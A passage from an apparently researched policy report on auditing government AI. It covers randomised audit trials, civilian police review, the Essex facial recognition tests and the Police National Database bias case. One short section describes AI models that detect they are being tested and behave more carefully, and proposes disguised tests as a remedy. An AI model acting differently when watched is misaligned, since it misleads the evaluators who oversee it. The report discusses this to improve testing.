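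The Brazilian government used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal funds. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. In their 2016 working paper, they attributed most of the reduction to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election. Of the four studies, this one most closely resembles how institutions would review government AI, because one public body audited another and the effect lasted beyond the audit. But the reduction is small, and some of it could reflect municipalities learning to hide corruption better.

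The fourth study, *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), used random inspections by California's workplace safety agency to measure the effect of an inspection. The agency already chose some sites in dangerous industries at random, as the economist David Levine (2012) told Congress. The study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not inspected, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, but the margins of error are wide, and the true fall in injuries could be as small as 2%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or drove firms out of business. The study doesn't settle whether audits cause delay, because the inspectors visited businesses that were already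 running.

### Civilian review of the police

Research on the police themselves is less encouraging. Many American cities have created civilian review boards, which let people outside the force examine complaints against officers. *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing* (Krishnamurthy, 2023) used data on 242 large cities from 1980 to 2020 to compare cities that created a board with similar cities that had not. It found no detectable change in police killings, arrests for minor offences or the share of murders solved in the five years after a board began work. Minor arrests of Black residents fell in the first year and then returned to their earlier level.

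Kim (2022), in *The Effect of Civilian Oversight on Police Organizational Performance*, described how civilian oversight boards might hold police to account even without the power to discipline them. But Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) cite Kim's study as evidence that boards are not associated with changes in arrests, crime or the use of force. Their own paper, *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, reports a survey experiment on public trust.

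These results are weaker than they sound, partly because cities were not randomly assigned a board. Cities often create one after a scandal, when police behaviour may already be changing for other reasons. Killings are also rare, at about 1.4 per city per year in Krishnamurthy's data, so a board could prevent a few without a statistically detectable effect. Minor arrests were about 9% lower after a board began work, close to the fall in injuries in California, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

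Krishnamurthy blames the boards' lack of power, since about 90% of them cannot discipline an officer. St Louis created its board after a police officer killed Michael Brown in nearby Ferguson in 2014. Over roughly the next six years the city's police shot 53 people, 27 fatally, and the board reviewed none of the cases. This explanation is plausible, but Krishnamurthy had too few strong boards in the data to test whether they do better. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, describes a 2019 study of 80 jurisdictions that gives the explanation some support. Boards were associated with smaller racial disparities in police killings and in arrests for disorderly conduct, and the size of the difference depended on how far a board could investigate. But Ochs, in *Public Participation in Policing*, found that one type of citizen review, the "process audit", was associated with more lethal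 force.

Publishing records doesn't seem to be enough to reduce misconduct either. In 2020, New York repealed a law that had kept police disciplinary files secret. Nahra (2025), in *This Is What Transparency Looks Like*, tracked misconduct in the city's police force before and after the repeal and found that it did not fall.

Stronger oversight can change what officers do, but not always as reformers intended. After a corruption scandal in the Los Angeles police, formal oversight rose sharply in 1998 and fell again in late 2002. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) found that arrests fell by 40% relative to crime when oversight rose, then returned to their old level when it fell. Nothing similar happened in the neighbouring sheriff's department. Officers called their response "drive and wave", meaning that they drove past trouble without getting involved. Some of the arrests they skipped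 may have been bad ones, but the whole change would have looked like an improvement if measured only by complaints or wrongful arrests. Police under pressure over facial recognition could similarly ignore the system's alerts, which would reduce wrongful stops but also the number of wanted people they caught.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about who hires the auditor carries over best to government AI, because it has little to do with pollution. A police force that picks the contractor to test its cameras is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory that chose its own auditor. A government could copy most of the reform by choosing testers at random from an approved list, paying them from a central fund, and having a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests. The main obstacle would be finding enough testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the trial's first year, whereas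 few laboratories can test facial recognition in the street, and fewer have staff cleared to see an intelligence system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would probably suit classified systems.

Repeating a test only works if there is a right answer to compare it with. Two laboratories can measure the same chimney, and California's injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, which did not depend on what the inspectors wrote. A tester who sends volunteers past a police camera knows the right answers. But in most cases nobody finds out whether an asylum seeker was telling the truth, so software that rates their truthfulness can't be checked this way. Auditors who can't measure errors will tend to check documents, as they did in Indonesia.

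The trials also dealt largely with faults that people knew about or could easily have discovered. Village officials who stole money knew they were doing it, and a factory could measure its own waste water. The threat of an audit or inspection works on such people. The closest equivalent in security AI is deliberate misuse of a watchlist, and Olken's results suggest that the certainty of an audit would deter some of it. For errors that nobody in the force has noticed, the California results are more relevant, since employers rarely intend injuries. A similar fall of about 9% in AI errors would be well worthwhile, but most errors would remain.

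Sanctions are another difference. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory, and Brazilian audits led to more legal action. Courts and European data protection regulators can give orders, so their scrutiny should work more like the trials. Audit offices can't give orders, so they are closer to the review boards, although they have better access and the legislature's attention. This is uncertain, because the trials and the board studies differ in much more than the reviewers' powers. Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to test against. The US federal rules on high-impact AI set no maximum error rate, so an auditor who finds that a system wrongly flags one person in 200 can't point to a breach.

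Repeat tests are also harder when a system can change between tests. In Gujarat, the colleges typically repeated a reading ten days after the auditor took it. A second test of AI would need the same software version and settings, or an honest first tester could look dishonest. Gujarat's plants also knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder that day. A police force given notice could similarly raise its system's threshold for the test and lower it afterwards. Surprise checks of the system's logs would make this much riskier for the force.

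The jobs that went to relatives in Java show the risk of auditing too narrowly. If auditors test only live facial recognition, officers may do more retrospective searches, where a wrong match can also lead to an arrest. An audit of all the force's uses of facial recognition would be slower and more expensive, but harder to avoid.

A government could test much of this directly. The US federal inventory lists 445 high-impact uses, nearly as many as the 473 plants in Gujarat, and a lottery could decide which uses to audit first. But the systems have no common measure of failure, since a program that matches faces and one that assesses travellers go wrong in different ways. It would be easier to study many police forces that use the same facial recognition software and choose by lottery which of them get surprise tests. Researchers would still have to measure errors in the forces not chosen.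 The Gujarat team withheld its plant readings from the regulator, but a tester who discovered that a camera was causing wrongful arrests could hardly stay silent until the trial ended.

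## Independent tests of how accurately a system works

Any trial of surprise tests would need a count of each camera's errors. Police records can't provide this count because they don't show whom the software missed, so testers send volunteers past the camera.

### How to test a street camera

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has tested at least two facial recognition products this way. It tested software from the Japanese company NEC for the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, using footage from 2022 (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). It reused that footage to test a rival product from the Israeli company Corsight (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, 2026).

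The 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, came from acting agencies and the police cadets. Each posed for a police-style mugshot and then walked past the cameras about ten times during one of five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge at every pass. Roughly 132,000 members of the public appeared in the same footage. They gave the software a realistic workload, but the laboratory discarded the alerts they triggered because it could not know who they were.

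The volunteers therefore had to play both the wanted people and the innocent crowd. The laboratory first ran the footage through the software with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, to see how many of them the software would find. It then took the photographs off and ran the footage again, so that any alert for a volunteer had to be false. In both runs the laboratory set the threshold very low, at 35, and recorded the score of every match, so that it could work out the results at any higher threshold.

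False alerts are rare, so the laboratory made them more likely by filling the watchlist with about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, far more than any list police have used in the street. It then divided the measured rate of false alerts by 100 to estimate the rate for a list of 1,800. This is reasonable if false matches are spread evenly across the list, but less so if a few bad photographs cause most of them.

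| Threshold | Volunteers correctly identified | False alerts in 3,988 passes (180,000 photographs) | Estimated false-alert rate (1,800 photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | below 1 in 100,000 |

The laboratory then split these results by sex, age and ethnicity, and tested whether the differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. It called the software "equitable" at a given setting if it found no significant difference between groups, or if the difference was too small to matter to the people affected. For false alerts, it used the limit suggested by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, which is a rate below 1 in 1,000.

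### The Essex cameras

Essex Police, in England, began regular deployments of Corsight's live facial recognition software in August 2024. In a small test of its own that July, the force sent officers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups past the cameras. It concluded that a threshold of 45 was safe, and chose 55 to be more cautious. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed that the force's published assessment of the system also relied on a threshold of 0.6 from the NPL's test of NEC's software. Each product scores faces differently, so that threshold did not apply to Corsight's.

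The force then commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge to test the system in use. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past marked police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were running. At a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups. Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments, puts the gap between Black and white participants at about ten people in every 100 in *Equality impact assessment* (2026).

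The main Cambridge finding was that the cameras were more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist than white people on it. If 100 Black suspects and 100 white suspects walked past, the cameras would catch about ten more of the Black suspects. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told reporters that an offender's chances of being identified "are greater if you're Black". Police watchlists also include missing people, and the same gap would make Black missing people more likely to be found. Most of the worry about facial recognition has instead concerned innocent Black people whom the software mistakes for somebody else.

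The Cambridge team recorded six false alerts. Black participants accounted for four of these but only 24% of the 2,251 observations. If false alerts occurred at random, Black participants would account for at least four out of six about 3% of the time. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain the result, but called it "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* tells the public that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, but six false alerts are too few to support that much reassurance.

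Deployments stopped on 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause to three false alerts in the previous nine days, but also lists it among the force's responses to the Cambridge study. The force told journalists that the study was the reason. The pause became widely known only in March 2026, through an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

During the pause, Corsight told the force that it had reduced the gap in correct identifications and was working on further improvements. The force also tightened its rules on image quality. The software now compares a passer-by's face with the watchlist only when the face is at least 60 pixels wide, up from 50, and rejects any watchlist photograph in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide.

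The NPL's results reached the force about three months after Cambridge's and were more reassuring. At a threshold of 55, the software identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The differences in false alerts were not significant either. The laboratory judged the software equitable at thresholds of 55, 60, and 61 or above, which the force summarises as 55, 60 and 65.

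In November 2025 the force took the conflicting results to the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent advisory body. The committee told the force not to ignore either study. It suggested bringing the two teams together to see whether they could explain why their results differed, and testing the software regularly in a way that suited the population of Essex. The force says it adopted the committee's recommendations, though its public account doesn't mention a joint meeting.

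It does describe advice from Paul Taylor, the chief scientific adviser to the police, who advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55, because the cameras would miss more dangerous offenders. Essex resumed deployments in April 2026 at 55, the threshold it had used all along. It now plans to review its alerts every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that, by Corsight's count, the cameras then scanned 353,000 faces without a false match and led to 57 arrests.

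The police commissioned both studies. Essex Police hired the Cambridge team and says that it commissioned the NPL test with the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council. The laboratory and Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* instead list the customers as the National Biometric Function and the office of the chief scientific adviser. Taylor was therefore interpreting a test that his own office had helped to commission. There is no sign that either team softened its findings, and the Cambridge researchers gave Essex Police an unwelcome answer. But the police chose the testers, much as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. Essex Police had both sets of results by November and published them the following March.

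### Why the two studies disagreed

The studies disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both found that the software was best at identifying Black men. The NPL found a gap of 3.2 percentage points between Black and white volunteers of both sexes at thresholds of both 55 and 40. At 55 the laboratory could not rule out chance, but at 40 the gap was statistically significant because the volunteers' individual results varied less. The lack of significance at 55 therefore doesn't mean that the gap had disappeared.

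The same product found 89% of wanted people in the NPL test but 51% in the Cambridge test, possibly because the conditions differed. The NPL used recordings made on bright summer days and had told its volunteers not to look down at their phones, whereas the Cambridge actors walked past working police vans in February. A small piece of evidence from the force supports the lower figure. After a deployment in October 2024, officers replayed the day's footage at a threshold of 40 and got nine alerts instead of five. The extra four appeared to be people on the watchlist whom the cameras had missed. One of the original five alerts was false, so the cameras had caught four of at least eight wanted people.

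The difference in difficulty could explain much of the difference in bias. Suppose that Black people's matches score higher on average by a quarter of a standard deviation. In an easy test that finds 89% of white participants, nearly everyone is well above the threshold, so the advantage raises the figure for Black participants to only 93%. In a hard test that finds 50% of white participants, many people are close to the threshold, so the same advantage raises the figure to 60%. These gaps of four and ten points are close to what the two teams found. This explanation is a guess, and the meeting the committee proposed would have been a good place to check it.

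The NPL says the differences between groups arose partly because more of its Black volunteers came on 28 July, at Piccadilly Circus, when the software did best for everybody. The true racial gap in its data may therefore be smaller than it looks. But the gap between Black men and white men was about eight points, or three times its margin of statistical error. That would be strong evidence if the laboratory had set out to compare only those two groups, but six groups can be paired in 15 ways, and the largest gap will often look impressive.

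The teams also had to account for people being tested more than once. Cambridge's 2,251 observations came from 188 people, about 12 each, and someone the software recognises once will probably be recognised again. Treating each pass as separate evidence would therefore make a racial gap look more certain than it was. The NPL allowed for the repetition by calculating a rate for each person and then averaging across people.

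The software may have changed since. Cambridge finished its research in June 2025, and Jennings dates the NPL's testing to May 2025, so both studies probably describe the product before Corsight adjusted it. If so, the company's own claim is the main evidence that the gap has narrowed.

### Choosing the threshold

Essex Police kept its threshold at 55, although the Cambridge team suggested a lower one. The force presents the NPL's results as support for 55, but the laboratory's objection to lower thresholds depends on the length of the watchlist. With 18,000 photographs and a threshold of 50, the NPL expected about one false alert for every 375 passes by Black women, which breaks the national limit, and judged the software not equitable. With 1,800 photographs, it expected about one in 3,700 and judged the software equitable at both 50 and 45. Essex has used about 2,000 photographs on average,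 and for a list of that size the two studies were compatible.

Taylor accepted that the force could go down to 51, but doubted that it was worthwhile. The cameras would identify 1.7% more of the wanted people, but false alarms would rise by 0.23%. The false-alarm figure matches the NPL's results for 180,000 photographs. With 2,000 photographs, the increase would be about 90 times smaller, or one more false alarm for every 39,000 faces.

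Even so, Taylor may have been right. Before the pause, Essex counted 2,586,230 faces over 76 deployments, with 350 correct alerts and four false ones. At the NPL's rates, a threshold of 51 would have found about seven more wanted people and caused about 66 more false alerts. But the same rates imply nearly 50 false alerts at a threshold of 55, and the force recorded four. If the rates overstated the extra false alerts by the same proportion, there would have been only about five, and the decision would have been much closer.

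A lower threshold might not have eliminated the racial gap. In the NPL's data, lowering it from 55 to 40 nearly halved the gap between Black men and white men but left the overall gap between Black and white people unchanged. The lower threshold also produced far more false alerts. At 40, with the full list of 180,000, the software raised a false alert on about 10% of passes by Black women but 0.2% of passes by white women.

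### How many false alerts are too many

Whether a false-alert rate is acceptable depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 faces, 20 of them belong to people on the watchlist, and the system finds half of those, as it did in Chelmsford.

| False-alert rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 50 | 10 | 17% |
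| 1 in 10,000 | about 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 57,000 | about 1 | 10 | 92% |

National guidance suggests a limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned, and the procedure that Essex Police (2026) adopted in April calls that limit proportionate. Over 2.6 million faces, a system running at that rate would have raised about 2,600 false alerts alongside the 350 correct ones, so most of its alerts would have been wrong. A limit on the share of alerts that are wrong would protect the public better, because it would allow fewer false alerts when fewer wanted people were about.

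An officer checks each alert before anyone approaches the person, which should catch some mistakes. The NPL did not test this step, so its results don't show how many false alerts would lead to a stop.

The public also needs reliable figures, and an outside auditor could have quickly caught two problems in those published by Essex Police. The force's web page gives the chance of a false alert as "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The two figures seem to come from the NPL's results for watchlists of 180,000 and 1,800. The page also gives the total for the 76 deployments as "more than 108,000 faces", while Jennings counts nearly 2.6 million. The smaller number looks wrong, since a single deployment in October 2024 scanned 39,401 faces. With four false alerts, the rate would be about 1 in 27,000 using the smaller total and about 1 in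 650,000 using the larger.

### How many passes a test needs

If the true false-alert rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent passes without a false alert is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs enough passes to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* passes, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 passes without a false alert, and showing that it is below 1 in 57,000 takes about 171,000.

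The rule applies to each group separately. The NPL test included 60 Black women, who made about 600 passes. Finding no errors in 600 passes would show only that the error rate was below 1 in 200. To check the 1 in 1,000 limit directly for six groups, a tester would need about 18,000 passes.

Passes by the same person also aren't independent. At a threshold of 55, the NPL recorded seven false alerts from three volunteers. Its averages for each group imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, on about half of her walks past the cameras. Presumably she looks like someone on the watchlist. Another hundred passes by her would reveal very little about other Black women, so the number of people matters more than the number of passes.

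The laboratory's long watchlist makes up for much of this. The test produced no false alerts at a threshold of 63. If each person counts as one trial, 60 Black women without a false alert would put the rate below about 1 in 20 against a watchlist of 180,000 photographs. That scales to below about 1 in 2,000 against 1,800 photographs, which is within the national limit. But the laboratory's watchlist contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, and the laboratory warns that a watchlist's make-up can change which groups get false alerts. Essex Police doesn't normally record the ethnicity of the people on its watchlists, so it can't easily tell how well the test matches its own practice.

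Real deployments involve far more faces. By the rule of three, 353,000 scans without a false match would put the overall rate below about 1 in 118,000, provided that officers recognised every false match and the faces mostly belonged to different people. But the software deletes faces that don't match, so nobody knows how many Black women walked past or can calculate their false match rate. The force's quarterly reviews will have the same limitation because they cover people who triggered an alert, and so can't reveal a white suspect whom the cameras missed.

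### What photographs in a laboratory leave out

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids the shortage of volunteers by using millions of photographs. Its ongoing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation uses images that the developers have never seen, such as mugshots and visa photographs. One part tests whether a system can tell if two pictures show the same person, as an airport gate does. Another tests how well it finds a face in a very large database, which is closer to police work. With so many images, NIST can measure rare errors for each demographic group. In 2019 it reported that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others, depending on the product.

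The 16 products at the top of NIST's ranking miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find when false matches are held to 0.3% of searches, according to Policing Insight. Corsight's software missed 11% in the NPL's street footage and 49% in Chelmsford. The comparison is rough because the products and tests differ, but street conditions probably account for most of the drop in accuracy.

When London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police asked the NPL to test Corsight's facial recognition software, they already knew from NIST's work that it performed well. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that they wanted to know how it would perform in their own operations. On a shopping street, people move, turn their heads and wear sunglasses, and the light changes. The NPL found that the software's success rate ranged from 84%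 on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. That difference was statistically significant and slightly larger than any difference between demographic groups.

Police can also misread laboratory results. When Essex Police chose its supplier, Corsight provided figures that it said came from NIST, and Jennings still cites them as evidence of low bias. The figures use a threshold at which the software wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of photographs of white men. At that threshold, the false-match rate was 11 in 10,000 for Black women and 5 in 10,000 for white women. The software therefore wrongly matched Black women more than twice as often as white women, but Jennings subtracts one rate from the other and gets a difference of 6 in 10,000, which sounds tiny. The threshold was also far too low for use on the street. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a watchlist of 2,000 would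 trigger a false alert for nearly nine passers-by in ten. Even equal rates at that threshold would be weak evidence of equal rates at a much stricter one. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support Corsight's accuracy figures or its claim to have the least biased software.

Even the NPL's street test did not cover problems with watchlist photographs, which led to false alerts in Essex. In October 2024 the cameras flagged an innocent person in Southend because somebody had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original picture. The force and Corsight changed the software to reject such images, but the following August it accepted another tiny file and flagged another innocent person. Five days later it falsely flagged a person who closely resembled the suspect, with a score of 55.19, barely over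 the threshold. Three days after that, it matched a passer-by with a side-on photograph of a missing child, with a score of 75.

The NPL saw no false alerts above 61. But it had photographed its volunteers face-on, in good light and on the same day that they walked past the cameras, and its other pictures were custody photographs. Police looking for a missing child have to use whatever pictures the family can find. Raising the threshold to 63 would not have prevented the false alert for the missing child, and neither would requiring a minimum pixel count, since the image file was large. Poor-quality images explain all four false alerts, as the force claims, only if "poor quality" includes a sharp picture taken from the wrong angle.

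The force discovered this problem itself, after its officers had stopped innocent people. An outside tester could have found it earlier by checking the volunteers against the force's real watchlists, including the thumbnails and family snapshots. This test would need access to sensitive police records, which an independent laboratory can get only if the force agrees or the law requires it.

### Systems that may recognise a test

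A general-purpose AI model, of the kind an agency might use to summarise intelligence or help assess asylum claims, can detect that a test question looks artificial, whereas facial recognition software can't distinguish a volunteer from anyone else in front of the camera. If the model then behaves more carefully than usual, the tester will overestimate how well it works. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, though engineers had deliberately programmed them to.

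Models sometimes write, in the middle of a task, that they are probably being tested. They may still behave as they otherwise would, and a simple test of accuracy gives them less reason to act differently. But the tester can then no longer assume that good behaviour in the test will continue in use.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have studied how models could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026, *Loss of Oversight*). The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says the study draws on 25 interviews with experts, and that oversight matters more as AI systems take on longer tasks with less supervision.

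The best defence is probably to make the test look like ordinary work. The NPL hid its volunteers in a real crowd, and the Gujarat colleges repeated readings without warning. A tester could slip invented asylum files into a caseworker's real queue, or replay old cases whose outcome the agency now knows, and compare the results with the model's behaviour in an announced test. A large difference would suggest that the model had behaved differently in the announced test because it detected that it was being tested. The tester would have to work inside the live system, with the agency's permission, and make sure that no invented file led to a decision about a real person.

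## What agencies did after reviewers found faults

Several well-documented cases show how police forces and governments responded when a reviewer told them a system didn't work properly. A British case is the most revealing because journalists saw police documents describing what happened between the finding and its publication.

### The Police National Database

The Police National Database holds intelligence from police forces across the UK, including about 19 million custody photographs. Officers can use software from Cognitec to search these photographs for an unknown suspect. Police run about 25,000 of these retrospective searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

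The Home Office, which provides the database, upgraded the software in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the department's own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false matches for women than for men. In late 2023, while planning a large increase in searches, the department commissioned an independent test from the National Physical Laboratory, which has also tested street cameras.

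The laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024, as the policing minister Sarah Jones told Parliament (Jones (2026), in *Police*). Police chiefs learned of them in September. The software was more likely to suggest a wrong match when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces nationally, ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, at which the bias was much smaller.

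The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned at least one possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", according to the council's documents. The council reversed the change the following month, October 2024, the same month ministers first learned of the bias.

The public learned of the fault on 4 December 2025, about 21 months after the first findings reached the Home Office and 15 months after police chiefs heard. Earlier that year, the police inspectorate for England and Wales had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition and to search the database before closing any investigation that had a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The Home Office already had the laboratory's draft findings, but the advice made sense only if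 the inspectorate didn't know about them.

### How bad the fault was, and what fixing it would have cost

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) measured how often the software wrongly suggested a match for someone who was not in the database. At a low threshold, this false-positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, figures that Quinn also gives in the technology publication Digit. Women accounted for most of the false positives. Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women.

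The Home Office says the bias appears only "in a limited set of circumstances". This is hard to check because neither the department nor the police chiefs' council will say which threshold is in use.

A rough calculation suggests that the forces nevertheless had good reason to complain. The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. If 540 of every 1,000 searches were for someone in the database, the software would find about 535 of them. If it returned a wrong face in 5.5% of the other 460 searches, the highest of the three published rates, that would add 25 and bring the total to 560, matching the 56% that the forces reported. Raising the threshold cut that total to 140, so at least 395 of the 420 lost results would have included the right person.

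These assumptions favour the police, because real CCTV stills are often worse than test pictures and a search can return several wrong people along with the right one. Nobody has published how many of the possible matches were correct. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, said the episode raised the question of whether the technology is only useful if its users accept the biases. The calculation suggests that this goes too far, and that the higher threshold mostly deprived the police of good leads.

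But the council had more than two options. It could have kept the higher threshold for minor offences, or had a second operator check every result for the groups with the highest error rates. It could also have published the findings in 2024 and defended its decision. Accepting more errors to get more leads may have been reasonable, but it is harder to justify doing so without telling the people those errors would affect or the regulators who protect them.

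The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was one of the bodies that didn't know about the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) complained that the regulator had heard only the week before, despite "regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues, speaking for the local officials who oversee police forces, called the bias "concerning" and objected that police had been using the software without adequate safeguards.

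The regulator's complaint matters most because the regulator is the only outside body with the legal power to order a force to change how it processes personal data. The police chiefs and the Home Office could also have made the change, but they wanted more searches and more leads. For over a year, the people who knew about the fault had a reason to tolerate it, and the regulator did not know it existed.

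### Whether trained operators catch the errors

The Home Office's main defence is that people, not software, decide who becomes a suspect. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer checks them again. Police treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence, so they must find something else that links the person to the crime. The department says these safeguards were in place before the laboratory's test. After the findings, police chiefs reissued the training and guidance.

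The checks must catch some errors, since many wrong suggestions will look obviously wrong. But software that searches 19 million photographs for the most similar face will also make mistakes that are unusually hard for a person to spot. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using lists of faces selected by a passport-screening system. Volunteers gave the wrong answer more than half the time for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so the value of a human check depends heavily on who carries it out.

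Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the council's documents. That is weak evidence that there were none, because a wrongful arrest is counted only if the force realises it was wrong, traces it to the software and reports it. The figure also leaves out people whom officers questioned but didn't arrest.

The government asked the inspectorate, with help from the Forensic Science Regulator, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors have now reported, and CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises their findings in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). UK police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied on a possible match without enough other checks. Police didn't always record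 their searches, and forces held custody photographs that they should have deleted.

These findings weaken the Home Office's defence, which depends on officers always making the checks. They don't show how often officers failed to make them, and missing records will make that hard to establish. If nobody recorded a search that made someone a suspect, that person may never find out, and neither will an inspector looking for wrongful arrests.

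The 74% figure also suggests that police did not go back to the higher threshold, which had produced possible matches in only 14% of searches. The two figures may not cover the same searches, but the gap is very large. The findings did not reduce use of the software either. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, and the total for the year to March 2026 was about 15% higher.

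### The replacement software

In the long term, the Home Office plans to replace Cognitec's software with a product from another company, Idemia. In December 2025 it expected the new software to be operating in 2026. In March 2026 Jones promised police trials "in the coming months", and in November the department said that forces could start introducing the software from 2027. The existing software will therefore stay in use for almost three years after the Home Office first heard about the bias.

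The department now describes the new software as "without bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test makes the narrower claim that, at some settings, the software is accurate and shows no significant difference between groups. The choice of threshold therefore matters as much as before. The old software was also much less biased at a higher threshold, but the police rejected that threshold because it produced fewer leads.

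They could do so again. In a second written answer, also titled *Police*, Jones (2026) said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. According to the department's summary, policing can consider changing the new software's settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If forces complain about losing leads in 2027, the council will decide what to do. A simple precaution would be to require the council to publish the threshold and the error rates for each group whenever it makes a change.

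### The planned watchdog

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new oversight body for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The government had opened a public consultation on the day it published the laboratory's findings, and had also surveyed 3,920 adults. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers, monitor whether forces comply with the rules, and enforce standards. The framework will also cover public bodies other than the police.

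According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the body will advise on standards and make recommendations to ministers. If a force fails to comply with the regulations, the body can in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop the force from using the technology. The government will consult the body when writing a legal code of practice, and will make clear that police technology must be independently tested for bias by age, sex and race.

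William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, currently oversees part of this field and had asked for a body with powers of audit, inspection and compliance. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plan but says that it "lacks detail in a number of key areas". Webster wants to know:

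- which oversight arrangements Parliament will write into the law and which it will leave to the code of practice;
- how the law will measure whether a use is necessary and proportionate;
- who will decide whether a particular application works and is acceptable;
- how national technical standards will emerge;
- what "meaningful oversight" will involve in practice;
- how anyone will enforce the rules on private companies;
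- whether the body will have enough money and expertise.

Most of the answers will have to wait for the Police Reform Bill, which the government has yet to put before Parliament.

The Police National Database case is a useful test of the plan. A requirement for independent testing would have made little difference, because the laboratory did test the software and found the fault, and the failure came afterwards. The watchdog would have helped only if someone had been obliged to send it the results, and the government hasn't announced such a duty. Commenting on the case in December 2025, Webster called for "timely publication of relevant research" and for the Home Office to consider how to keep regulators informed.

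An injunction might not have been available either. It would apply to a force that broke the rules, but no rule set a maximum error rate for database searches, and the forces were following a national decision. Unless the code sets such a limit, or at least requires police to justify the threshold they choose, the watchdog might only be able to make recommendations to ministers, whose own department provides the database and wants police to use it more.

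### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

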